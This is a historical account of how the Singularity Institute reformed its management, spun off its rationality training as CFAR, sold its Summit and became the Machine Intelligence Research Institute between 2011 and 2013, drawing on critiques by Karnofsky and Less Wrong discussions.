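# How the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012–2013

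## The Singularity Institute in 2011: its activities and its people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. From 2000 until 30 January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which its staff usually shortened to Singularity Institute. In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, staff members Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) described the predicted "singularity" as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly quickly, to systems far more capable than all of humanity. The supposed mechanism is that a machine better than people at designing AI could repeatedly improve its own design. Between late 2011 and the end of 2013 the institute rebuilt its management, moved its reasoning courses into a separate charity,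 sold its annual conference, took its present name and turned from public outreach to mathematics.

### Why the institute began, and how its aim changed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a 20-year-old AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had proposed such an institution that January. The founders wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive as soon as possible. According to a strategy update that MIRI published after its change of leadership in 2023, they assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. In a note he later added to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky replaced the original idea of an open-source AI industry with a private team that would design a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, in three stages.

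Yudkowsky gave up the assumption when he looked closely at how one would give such a machine good aims. He called this the Friendly AI problem, and MIRI dates the institute's turn towards it to around 2003. By a Friendly AI, the institute meant a self-improving AI that reliably keeps humane goals. This is hard to achieve because a program that rewrites its own code might also rewrite, or come to misread, the goals its makers gave it. The change of aim took years. Yudkowsky had already published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, while the institute still meant to build the AI itself, and according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* its tax returns up to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2010 the stated purpose was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, to foster a community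 of researchers, and otherwise to improve humanity's chances of surviving its future technologies. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave a shorter version, which was to make sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

### Research, rationality training and the Summit

The institute had seven staff by the end of 2011 and spent about $956,000 that year, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

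The first was small-scale research. The winter fundraising page on MIRI's website lists three chapters for an academic volume, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, and four other papers as the written output of 2011. It also mentions seven research associates, who worked without pay. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter is a fair example of the work. It argues that human-level AI may come this century and may set off an intelligence explosion, and it ends with advice on how to make a controlled explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one. The chapter organizes and explains arguments that a few specialists already knew. The institute also had some original work, mainly in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Yudkowsky had posted open problems on the web, readers had proposed and refined solutions, and the work continued at a workshop and on a mailing list. But nobody on the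 staff worked full-time on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky divided his time between it and books and courses about rationality.

The institute's second activity was teaching rationality, by which it meant methods from cognitive science, probability theory and decision theory for forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions. In 2011 it ran a one-week Rationality Minicamp and a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp. Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) why an AI charity taught this. He argued that nobody can run a dozen trial intelligence explosions and learn from the results, so people have to reason past their biases and get the answer right before any experiment. He also said, more practically, that the courses brought in supporters.

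Most of those supporters met the institute through Less Wrong, a community website on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Its core was the Sequences, his long series of essays on how to think. Members also wrote posts, argued in the comments and voted on each other's contributions. According to the strategic plan, the site had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in London, New York, Paris and over 20 other places. Yudkowsky was also publishing a novel in instalments, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, to teach the same ideas. Muehlhauser had not expected much from the novel, but he then estimated that it accounted for a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the 2011 summer appeal.

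The third activity, and the one the public saw, was the Singularity Summit, a two-day conference on the future of science and technology that the institute had founded in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. More than 900 people came to the 2011 Summit in New York that October. The speakers included Kurzweil, Thiel, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ken Jennings, a champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The topics included regenerative medicine, economic stagnation, robotics and the neurobiology of consciousness. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists 24 sessions for that year, and only one, given by Yudkowsky, has Friendly AI in its title. The Singularity Institute (2011) reported in a summary for supporters that December that the event brought in over $300,000 in tickets and gifts.

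The institute used the term "movement-building" for its work gathering supporters and potential researchers through the Summit, Less Wrong and similar programs. People already disagreed in 2011 about whether this work was producing researchers.

### The people, and how such a charity runs

Yudkowsky was a research fellow and the source of most of the institute's ideas. Michael Vassar had been its President since 2009 and worked largely on networking and spreading its message. After the 2011 Summit he left to start a personalized medicine company, giving up his salary but keeping the title of President for the time being. Muehlhauser took over running the organization as Executive Director in November 2011. He had arrived as an intern in April and become a paid researcher at the end of the summer, two months earlier. One Less Wrong member asked whether promoting a recent intern would look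 bad. Muehlhauser replied that the institute did not expect people to pay their dues.

Salamon wrote papers and, with Yudkowsky, was designing a curriculum for the separate rationality charity the institute hoped to create. Carl Shulman, a long-standing volunteer who joined the staff as a researcher in the summer of 2011, had written on arms races and AI. He also kept in touch with the "optimal philanthropy" movement, whose members tried to work out where donations do the most good. Michael Anissimov, the Media Director, handled publicity and was helping Muehlhauser with a new website. The other two paid staff were Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, who organized the Summit, and Louie Helm, who raised money.

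A board of directors oversees an American charity, approves its plans and chooses the executive director, who runs it from day to day. Charities above a certain size must also file a public yearly return, Form 990, with the federal tax authority. In it they report how many voting directors they have, how many of those are independent, how many people they employ, and where their money comes from and goes. The Foresight Institute, another small charity concerned with future technology, reported three voting directors, two of them independent, and no employees in its 2013 return.

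*SIAI—An Examination* (2011) reviews the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009. A Less Wrong member unconnected with the institute wrote it to decide whether to donate. He found that the institute relied heavily on a few large donors and that $118,803 had been stolen from it in 2009, but also that the Summit had begun to pay for itself, and he decided to give. He could not judge the quality of the research from the returns, and he suggested that donors would need some way to do so in the coming years.

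### The complaint about research quality

That question came up within hours of Muehlhauser's appointment, when he invited questions on Less Wrong in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011). The two questions that readers voted highest were both about research.

A user called XiXiDu asked what the institute would tell someone as able as Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, if he offered to work on Friendly AI for free. In his December video, Muehlhauser answered with a handful of problems, including how an agent should make decisions when it can edit the code that makes them, and how an AI can have preferences about the outside world instead of about a reward signal. He admitted that the institute had yet to explain these problems in full technical detail because it was short of researchers and money.

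The other, harsher question came from a user called quartz, who wrote that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Quartz thought this would hamper its plan to find recruits through professors, and was probably also a sign that it had done little good work. On the second point, quartz cited Yudkowsky's remark at the Summit that building a Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of general AI, and rather little knowledge specific to friendliness. If so, quartz argued, ordinary researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognize good work from the institute, and they were not doing so. Quartz considered its publications, including Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory, to be mostly high-level arguments.

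James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he was an academic and did believe it. When pressed for details, he cited Yudkowsky's writings, which he was using in a book and in his game theory classes. Shulman replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had called the decision theory work a major advance, though Chalmers was frustrated that the institute had not done more to bring it to academic specialists. Chalmers, Miller, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had all said that the institute's work helped their own. Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue, had named three inspirations for his dissertation, Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI*, and had discussed the last at greatest length. Shulman granted that these people were a minority and that the institute was poorly integrated with academia.

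Shulman's list shows that "essentially no academics" was an exaggeration. It does little to answer the argument about AI researchers, because everyone on it except Omohundro worked in philosophy or economics. The people on it were also not entirely disinterested, since Chalmers, Omohundro, Miller and Bostrom had all spoken at the Summit.

Another commenter then asked whether years of blogging had produced even one full-time Friendly AI researcher. Shulman did not claim that they had, but said that talented people in mathematics and computer science were showing interest. There was not much of a team or a research program for them to join, he said, and Yudkowsky would return to AI once his book was done. Shulman was fairly confident that, with plenty of money, he could assemble a competent group from people he already knew. He was less sure of getting a world-class one, and pointed out that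 the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

The commenter was not reassured, and feared that a merely competent team might prove a design safe and be wrong. Cryptographers, after decades of proving systems secure, still find errors in their proofs or gaps in their formal definitions of "secure". Both problems looked harder to avoid in a proof of friendliness, and Shulman agreed. The objection applies directly to the mathematical program the institute was about to adopt.

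Muehlhauser began his reply to quartz, in the December video, with academic journals. In March 2011, before he joined the institute, he had urged it to publish in them. He had since changed his mind because journals take from four months to two years, much of the labour goes into polishing, and more people read a good blog post. But quartz wanted to see something else within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI as good as the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser said he would love to see one too, provided it did not explain how to build dangerous systems. He reckoned that the thinking for 30 to 40 papers was already done and that they only needed someone to write them. Quartz and the other critics suspected that much of the thinking was still to be done.

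### Main events, November 2011 to December 2013

Most of these dates come from the *Timeline*. Its overview table puts the name change in 2012, but its dated entry gives the correct day.

- November 2011: Muehlhauser becomes Executive Director and takes questions on Less Wrong.
- 16 January 2012: MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) begins a series of monthly reports to supporters.
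- 8 May 2012: The institute announces the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the new home of its rationality training.
- 11 May 2012: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, publishes a long critique of the institute on Less Wrong.
- 6 August 2012: The institute sends out the first of its monthly newsletters.
- 13–14 October 2012: The institute holds its last Singularity Summit, in San Francisco.
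- 11–18 November 2012: The institute holds its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection.
- 6 December 2012: Singularity University, a separate Silicon Valley education organization, announces that it has bought the Summit.
- December 2012: In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) the institute asks donors to support its move from movement-building to research.
- January 2013: Anissimov leaves the staff.
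- 30 January 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- February 2013: MIRI opens its new website, intelligence.org.
- December 2013: MIRI ends its first year under the new name with an income of $1.72 million and spending of $0.70 million, by ProPublica's figures.

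## Management, accounts and staff: the reforms of 2011 to 2013

The complaints about research came mostly from outsiders, but the harshest critic of management was the institute's own new director, Muehlhauser. He wrote on Less Wrong in May 2012 that during his internship a year earlier he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he "could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty". He said others on the staff had felt the same. By the time of the post he was happy to ask for money, and he listed many changes that had been made.

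### The institute in early 2011

In February 2011, before Muehlhauser arrived, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows program, and some of Murray's colleagues. Karnofsky's notes (2011), with corrections from Murray and Willey, describe a handful of people working on rather different things.

Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing scientific literature, such as that on nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. Murray's program brought people to live and work with the institute for a few months. It cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff thought the donations it brought in nearly covered that. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000.

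Karnofsky asked what the institute would do with substantially more money. The staff had no immediate plans for it, though they thought a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. He also asked why they had so few impressive achievements, and they answered that they had often changed course. Yudkowsky, for example, had been designing a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky left unconvinced that the institute had the right team or the right approach, but he promised to keep watching.

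Some reforms had already begun, and Muehlhauser gave most of the credit for them to Willey, who joined in December 2009. She set up what he called a "real" board with officers, which met monthly from February 2010. She began compiling monthly financial reports that December, tracked the costs of the Summit and looked for sponsors, and had a large part in canceling programs that returned little for their cost. But the institute still had no strategic plan and no working record of its donors, and hardly anyone supervised the staff from day to day.

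### The theft

Willey arrived in the month the institute's worst management failure became public. The institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080, and the loss wiped out the year's surplus. The Form 990 for 2009 attributes the loss to a contractor. Police arrested one person that December, and an early police item put the loss at about $51,000, so the institute probably learned the full extent only later. Muehlhauser's accounts differ in some details, as his May 2012 list dates the theft to 2010, and in July he wrote of two former employees rather than a contractor.

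A single contractor had the account access the job required, and nobody else was watching the accounts closely. The staff had informally expected an accountant, whom the institute shared with two other charities, to notice anything odd.

The board discussed whether to report the theft and expected to lose donations if it did. According to one of those involved, it reported the theft anyway, partly because it did not want secrets that others could expose and partly because it felt it owed its donors honesty. It also wanted to protect other charities, since someone who steals from charities typically goes through several before one accepts the embarrassment of prosecuting. Muehlhauser said he knew of another charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody.

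Vassar emailed supporters that December that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it, and that the legal case limited what he could add. In the comments on *SIAI*, the outside review of the institute's tax returns, a defender explained that the institute had pressed criminal charges to deter others. Some readers wanted the police report and a copy of the contract but did not get them.

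In early 2012 the institute won stipulated judgments (court orders whose terms both sides have accepted) against the two people. By July these covered the full amount, but the institute had recovered only several thousand dollars of the money. An order to repay money does not show how a prosecution ended, though one Less Wrong reader guessed from the mention of these judgments that the criminal case had failed.

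By 2011 board members could view the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. Muehlhauser then merged accounts so that there were fewer to monitor. At least three staff members checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was on neither the staff nor the board. These controls were complete by the summer of 2012 and addressed a known failure more directly than any of the other reforms.

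### A new director and a first plan

Vassar had suggested giving up his salary several months before he left to start his company, and the institute then needed someone to run it. Muehlhauser described himself as the favorite choice, though he had no management experience. He had not thought himself special enough to apply as an unpaid visiting fellow until Helm, then a volunteer, called him on Skype and persuaded him. Nine months after that first contact he was Executive Director. One Less Wrong commenter counted this in the institute's favor, thinking that hardly any established organization would have handed control to an untrained intern without outside status.

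His method was to read what experts had written about a problem, consult people who cared about the mission and had solved the problem before, and then do what they said. When he called the institute's advisors after his appointment, most of them said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

He had already used something like this method on the strategic plan, one of his first projects as an intern. He spent over 100 hours on it with everyone in the organization, and the board ratified it in August 2011, three months before he took charge. A participant in the fellows program recalled several earlier attempts by the staff to write a strategy document, which together took between 400 and 1,800 hours. Each time they gave up because the work was taking too long, and they were left with a shared sense of the options that they found hard to explain to anyone else. The institute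 published Muehlhauser's plan and reviewed its progress against it in July 2012.

Karnofsky welcomed the plan but thought it was not demanding enough. He found hardly any targets by which outsiders could judge the institute, apart from basic ones such as designing a new website and vague ones such as publishing more papers.

### Reporting to supporters

By Muehlhauser's account, supporters heard very little about what the institute was doing before September 2011. Within six months they had monthly progress reports and question-and-answer sessions with him, and from August 2012 a newsletter. The institute also added a transparency page to its website. But Muehlhauser declined to publish the minutes of board meetings, so donors had to take the board's supervision of the staff largely on trust.

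He was also unsure whether openness helped with fundraising. One theory was that a charity that explains itself in detail gives donors better reasons to expect results. Another was that people give because they feel warmly towards a charity, so each further statement gives them something new to disagree with, and a short newsletter repeating the same few points raises more money. He worried that the second theory was closer to the truth. A reader replied that an institute whose wider mission included making people more rational could hardly raise funds by relying on their irrationality.

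### Supervision, records and accounts

Most of the other changes on Muehlhauser's list were ordinary office practice. Staff members now kept work logs and shared them with him, and he shared his with them and the board. He also met regularly with each staff member. After about a dozen staff dinners, people who had mostly worked apart knew each other better. Spreadsheets tracked the cost of each major project where possible. Before September 2011, the only such record he knew of was Willey's for the 2011 Summit.

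He described the old donor database as nonexistent or "very broken" and the new one as comprehensive. The old one was a half-hearted attempt that nobody completed. Fundraisers need such a database to tell easily who has given, how much, and who has stopped. The replacement was in use by May 2012.

The institute took longer to fix its bookkeeping. The outside review, *SIAI*, had already found oddities in the published returns. The return for 2006 opened with $95,105, although the previous year's figures implied $165,284. The reviewer concluded that no money was missing and that the institute had probably left some program expenses out of one part of the form. He suggested that it break down its program spending in more detail than the law required. Muehlhauser said that before September 2011 the institute had not followed best practices in bookkeeping and had ignored its accountant's recommendations.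 In May 2012 he was meeting consultants and looking for a good bookkeeper, and in July he was still interviewing candidates.

The institute could not be audited until its books were in order. In an audit, an independent accountant examines a charity's records and gives an opinion on its financial statements. A Less Wrong member raised the matter after telling a friend, an accounting student, about the theft. The friend said he would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser agreed that an audit was desirable, but replied that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, that many charities of the institute's size went without audits because of the cost, and that donors could earmark gifts for an audit. He ranked the possibility of free help from an accounting firm around number 27 on his urgent list.

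Yudkowsky added that the institute had recently passed an examination by the federal tax authority, and that charities normally began to have audits when their donations reached $2 million a year. He thought the tax authority set this threshold, though it matches a rule in Californian law. The institute's income was still below $2 million in 2013. MIRI did later have its accounts audited, and its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists net assets of $15.2 million.

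Muehlhauser wrote the list of improvements himself, to defend the institute on the day its best-known critic, Karnofsky, published his criticism. He claimed only that the list showed an institute "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Karnofsky had a good impression of the new leadership for similar reasons.

### Karnofsky's critique and Muehlhauser's reply

GiveWell had originally kept to fields such as poverty reduction, but its new branch, GiveWell Labs, could consider any cause, which allowed Karnofsky to assess the institute as a place to give. He sent Muehlhauser a draft of the assessment before publishing it on 11 May 2012 (Karnofsky 2012). Muehlhauser replied that he generally found the complaints either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this as a significant mark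 in the institute's favor.

Much of the post criticizes the institute's thinking about AI, such as its neglect of systems that only give advice. A Less Wrong member posted the part about the organization separately, as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, so that it would get its own discussion. In that part, Karnofsky argued that donors can judge a charity that distributes mosquito nets by the nets, because it repeats something that has worked before. The institute was attempting something nobody had done, so donors had to bet on its people, and he saw several reasons not to.

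Karnofsky had read a very large share of the institute's writing without finding a clear answer to his three basic objections about AI. He thought this reflected badly on its competence, since raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, published in July 2012, Muehlhauser agreed in part. He too wanted the arguments to be clearer, but said that writing them up took people who were able enough to do the research, willing to accept a charity's pay and unconcerned about an academic career. He also quoted Yudkowsky's defense that each critic has a different "obvious" solution to the problem. Kurzweil's was to merge people with machines, and Karnofsky's was the advice-giving system. This is a fair answer to the charge that the institute should have foreseen one particular objection. It is a weaker answer to readers who could not follow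 the main argument, one of whom Muehlhauser cited.

Muehlhauser conceded more on endorsements. The institute's staff had named Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive supporters, but Karnofsky had seen no public statement from either that endorsed its specific views, and he suspected from their talks at the Summit that they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to put his faith in transparency and strong institutions. In the 2011 interview the staff had also mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the San Francisco area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none and become a donor. Muehlhauser said that as far as he knew the institute had not tried very hard to collect endorsements. His best evidence was that the leading AI textbook gave several pages to AI risk and Friendly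 AI and discussed the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

Karnofsky next complained that the institute avoided testing its own ability. He argued that if its staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something outsiders could recognize, perhaps a product. In 2011 he had suggested speech recognition or translation software, and the staff had replied that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI might hasten the outcome they feared. In 2012 Muehlhauser objected that commercial work would distract from the mission. He agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but a forecast about the next 30 years gives little feedback along the way. He acknowledged that Bostrom's research group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did similar work and nevertheless had peer-reviewed papers and prizes.

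Karnofsky's sharpest criticism was that the institute's staff and supporters thought themselves more rational than other people, though he had seen no good evidence that they were. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but he argued that good essays about rationality did not show that their author was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball would not show that their author could play. He thought the best evidence would have been obvious success, such as a profitable company or a prestigious award. He feared that people who overrated their own reasoning would blame disagreement on other people's failings and hire those who already shared their views.

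Muehlhauser disputed the test, writing that psychologists have found that rationality predicts success in life only weakly and that inheriting a billion dollars works better. He still thought that people at the institute were generally more rational than most. But he granted that they, himself included, had often overestimated themselves, and that their leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development at many times in the past". Outsiders could check their judgment most easily in this area, so Muehlhauser was conceding a good part of Karnofsky's point.

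Karnofsky also saw a gap between the goal of Friendly AI and the staff's daily work, which was largely blogging and rationality training. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had lacked the money and recruits to form a research team, and had worked on getting both. He also gave the statement on the theft that Karnofsky had asked for, which covered the judgments and the new controls.

### Whether to reform the institute or start again

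Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the institute. Those who cared about the cause could instead put money into a donor-advised fund, which a charity holds and later distributes according to the donor's suggestions, and wait for a better organization. He thought this would serve the institute's mission better than donating to it.

Muehlhauser accepted that the mission mattered more than the organization. If someone started a more effective and equally flexible group, he wrote, the institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors and best people. But he thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to start a new one. It had already gathered attention, donors and talent, and it had learned to run an unusual charity. Its mission lay beyond most people's time horizon and reminded many of science fiction or apocalyptic religion, and few researchers were suited to it.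 A newcomer would have to spend years and a great deal of money to learn the same things, though he allowed that it would start without the institute's bad reputation.

This argument depends on how much the institute had learned in those years. Muehlhauser thought it had spent most of them failing at basic tasks, so its experience was of mixed value. But Karnofsky's alternative was also uncertain. One reader asked him how likely a better organization was to appear within five or ten years if donors simply put their money aside. The institute already existed and was visibly improving.

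Karnofsky did not change his recommendation after reading the replies. He thought Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky assumed it was enough to show that AI risk mattered enormously and that the institute compared well with the few others working on it, whereas he was comparing it with every other use of a donor's money. He added that the broader a group's mission, the more impressive its team should be. Some readers were also underwhelmed by the reply. One reported that a chat channel full of skeptics had summed up most of it as an admission that the institute was bad and a promise to improve.

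### Would a handbook have been enough?

Yudkowsky commented that none of the improvements on Muehlhauser's list could have happened without more funding than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He said that the donor database, the strategic plan, the worklogs and the monthly reports had cost very little, and that each of several research guides had taken him only 10 to 25 hours. He added that the more expensive items, such as proper bookkeeping and the new website, still cost less than some of the institute's past expenses, including apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. He said most of the improvements came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, a beginner's manual, and that the barrier had been "a gap in general rationality".

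Yudkowsky answered that Muehlhauser had misunderstood him, and that he had known he could not run the organization himself. The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said the money mattered because it kept the institute alive until a capable manager turned up, and because it let the institute take risks such as paying Muehlhauser to stay on. After they talked, Muehlhauser said he thought more highly of Yudkowsky's judgment, and that several things that had looked like avoidable errors now seemed harder to foresee.

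The most sympathetic outside view came from Gerard (2012), a Wikimedia volunteer with long experience of struggling charities. In *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, he argued that the institute had failed in the usual way. Small charities often take years to turn from a group of enthusiasts under a board into an organization with professional staff, and the changes look so obvious afterwards that everyone feels stupid. He had watched this happen at the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikimedia UK and an Australian music association. He thought the institute was different because rich supporters like Thiel had kept it going in the meantime. Gerard recommended *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* to anyone starting a charity.

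It then emerged that Yudkowsky had read the same book in 2000, when he was founding the institute, so reading it had not been enough. Salamon had also studied beginner's books while she managed the fellows program, but on management and personal productivity. The fellow who remembered this thought that people had been too exhausted by other problems to notice what was missing, and had hoped that somebody better suited would deal with it. He added that the program had partly been meant to find such people, including replacements for the managers. Another commenter with inside knowledge of the program doubted this. Its internal scoring system gave points for Less Wrong posts and conference papers but none for improving the organization, and when this commenter first offered to help run things, they were told that someone so competent would do better to start another business.

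The evidence suggests that a cheap manual contained most of the reforms, as Muehlhauser said, but that nobody carried them out until the institute had a director who treated them as his job. One commenter observed that keeping accounts is the easy part because there are books about it, whereas nobody has written a manual for original technical research, and most people who attempt it produce nothing. Another wondered whether the institute's staff, having ignored well-known advice in a field with established experts, were doing the same when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

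### Staff and board

Staff changes began before Muehlhauser took over. Murray resigned at the end of the summer of 2011 to pursue a business idea about making people more effective. The institute hired Helm as Director of Development in September, around the time Shulman and Muehlhauser became researchers. When he became director, Muehlhauser warned supporters that the research team had "taken a hit" by losing him, and asked for people who could write papers.

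Helm, Shulman and Muehlhauser had all done a good deal of volunteer work for the institute before it hired them, though Muehlhauser had done so for only a few months. This saved money and let the institute see how people worked before it paid them. It also meant hiring from among those who already agreed with the institute, which worried Karnofsky.

Muehlhauser responded to the shortage by paying for outside labor. By May 2012 remote collaborators were doing most of the institute's work, so that the staff could focus on what only they could do. He had a dozen papers in development, for which he directed the research and would write the final drafts while contributing 5 to 20 percent of the hours. He had also contracted Rachael Briggs, a philosopher known for her papers on decision theory, to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory in a form that a leading journal might accept. One skeptical reader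 found both arrangements odd for a research organization and said that the institute seemed more like a group of philosophers than scientists.

The board also changed after the theft, when three recent major donors joined Vassar and Yudkowsky. Donors had good reason to watch the money, which may be why the new controls took hold. But the directors now either came from the institute's leadership or had already given it substantial sums, and Karnofsky wanted the institute to listen to people who were not yet convinced. Tomer Kagan, who became involved through the Summit, was a donor and board member by July 2012.

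Muehlhauser expected Vassar, now an unpaid President, to keep networking for the institute wherever he went. In 2012 the institute's rationality teaching moved to CFAR, and some of the staff went with it. Anissimov left in January 2013. He and Vassar were the two people on the 2011 payroll who worked mainly on spreading the institute's message.

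## How rationality training became a separate charity

In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute committed to giving up rationality training, one of its main activities, so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI. It proposed to encourage a new organization that would teach rationality as the institute's own two camps had done that summer. This organization became the Center for Applied Rationality, though its teaching later proved hard to separate from the worry about AI that had inspired it.

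### The camps of 2011

The Rationality Minicamp ran in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011. The institute paid for tuition, meals and shared rooms, and 112 people applied for just over 20 places. Salamon, Muehlhauser and a third instructor, Divia Melwani, planned eight three-hour sessions on reasoning, five on social skills such as body language and dress, and three on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. The institute said it was paying because it hoped to find people who would train to do its research, fund it or influence events in other ways.

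The Boot Camp followed from mid-June into August and had ten places. Murray presented it as an experiment after a year of the visiting fellows program. According to Murray's *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), participants would spend the ten weeks practicing and do any reading beforehand. They would learn to bet at the right odds and to take account of what other people know. They would also try mindfulness meditation and "Rejection Therapy", in which people build social courage by making requests they know others will refuse.

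John Faben, a participant, began a blog about the classes with *The first four days* (2011). He wrote this first entry on a Sunday, about sessions held from Wednesday to Friday, and warned that he had probably already edited his memories into a better story. His warning applies to most of the evidence on whether the camps worked.

The main evidence is an anonymous exit survey from the Minicamp, which Salamon (2012) published in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, her advertisement for the next year's camps. On a scale from zero to ten, participants' median answer was 10 for how glad they were to have come, 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently, and 7 for whether their reasoning had improved. Salamon had asked them to be accurate rather than kind. But they had just spent a free week among new friends, and one commenter pointed out that people are terrible judges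 of what self-help has done for them, especially right after the event. Salamon also posted participants' complaints after a reader asked to see them.

Another participant wrote about the Minicamp almost a year later. He said he dressed better, felt more relaxed among strangers and used what he had learned there in his job at the games company Valve. The delay makes his report more useful than the survey, though he was only one person and a volunteer.

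### Reasons for a split

The institute always gave focus as its reason for the separation. For example, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) states that the staff would soon launch the new organization so that the institute could concentrate on AI risk.

Less Wrong members who discussed the plan gave other reasons. One argued that most people will never have anything to do with AI research, so improving their reasoning, however worthwhile, was not the institute's purpose. Donors to the institute expected their money to go to AI, and many people who would happily support better reasoning did not think a singularity was likely. Another thought the training could grow in a way the institute's other work could not. If it succeeded, every major city might have a self-supporting program, and the institute's managers would have little attention left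 for anything else.

The comments on Salamon's advertisement show how the camp's connection to the institute could put people off. One sympathetic reader would not have felt comfortable showing the advertisement to an outsider, because an expensive, intensive program run by enthusiasts reminded people of multilevel marketing and religious retreats. He wanted a breakdown of the costs to show that the camp was not a fundraiser for the institute. A participant in 2011 admitted that he and a friend had suspected the institute of being a little like a religion. The camp reassured him, and he thought its organizers had put almost too little emphasis on existential risk. In 2012 they dropped the three sessions on the subject, and people who were interested could arrange to talk to the staff about it instead.

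But AI was also the reason the teaching existed. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes the journalist Jennifer Kahn, who wrote in 2016 that Yudkowsky had found people dismissive of AI risk and unable to think clearly about it. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome that. The founders therefore hoped the classes would help with AI, even though they kept the subject out of them.

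### Names, papers and dates

The new charity was incorporated before the board approved the plan to encourage it. Its articles of incorporation, dated 18 July 2011, call it the Feynman Foundation. The staff did not use that name in their reports, and during the winter they called the project Rationality Group or Rationality Org. Salamon's advertisement in March 2012 called it "CMR". The final name appeared on 8 May in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), and the corporation amended its articles to match on 10 July.

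It is less clear when the charity gained its tax status. A US charity with 501(c)(3) status pays no income tax on donations, and its donors can deduct them from their taxable income. Rice and Naik date the approval to 26 July 2011, eight days after the articles. They give the same date for the approval of the articles, so they may have confused the two events. In its July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012) described the status as "recently granted". A date shortly before the newsletter is more likely, because the institute was writing at the time and the tax authority usually takes months to approve applications.

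The same newsletter promised a full separation "later this year". In December 2012 the Singularity Institute described CFAR as "now-separate" and told donors that CFAR would soon run its own fundraiser.

### Founders, staff and shared people

The EA Forum is a site for the effective altruism movement, earlier called optimal philanthropy. Its encyclopedia entry *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders. Galef became president. Smith appears in the early advertisements under his first name, Michael.

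Of the four, only Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, was on its regular staff in 2011. By the spring of 2012 the organizers were paying her, Galef and Smith $3,000 a month each, the same as Salamon's old salary. Yudkowsky had led the project with her that winter, and she later recalled taking up CFAR at his suggestion, but he stayed at the institute. According to the July newsletter, he was putting his books on hold and returning to AI after a long absence. Freeing Yudkowsky may have mattered more to the institute than any saving on salaries.

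The institute also provided CFAR's original funding, and the two organizations drew on the same small group of people for years. CFAR's board in 2022 included Jesse Liptrap, who had been the institute's treasurer in 2012 but not a member of its staff, and Michael Blume, one of the donors who offered to match gifts to the institute that winter.

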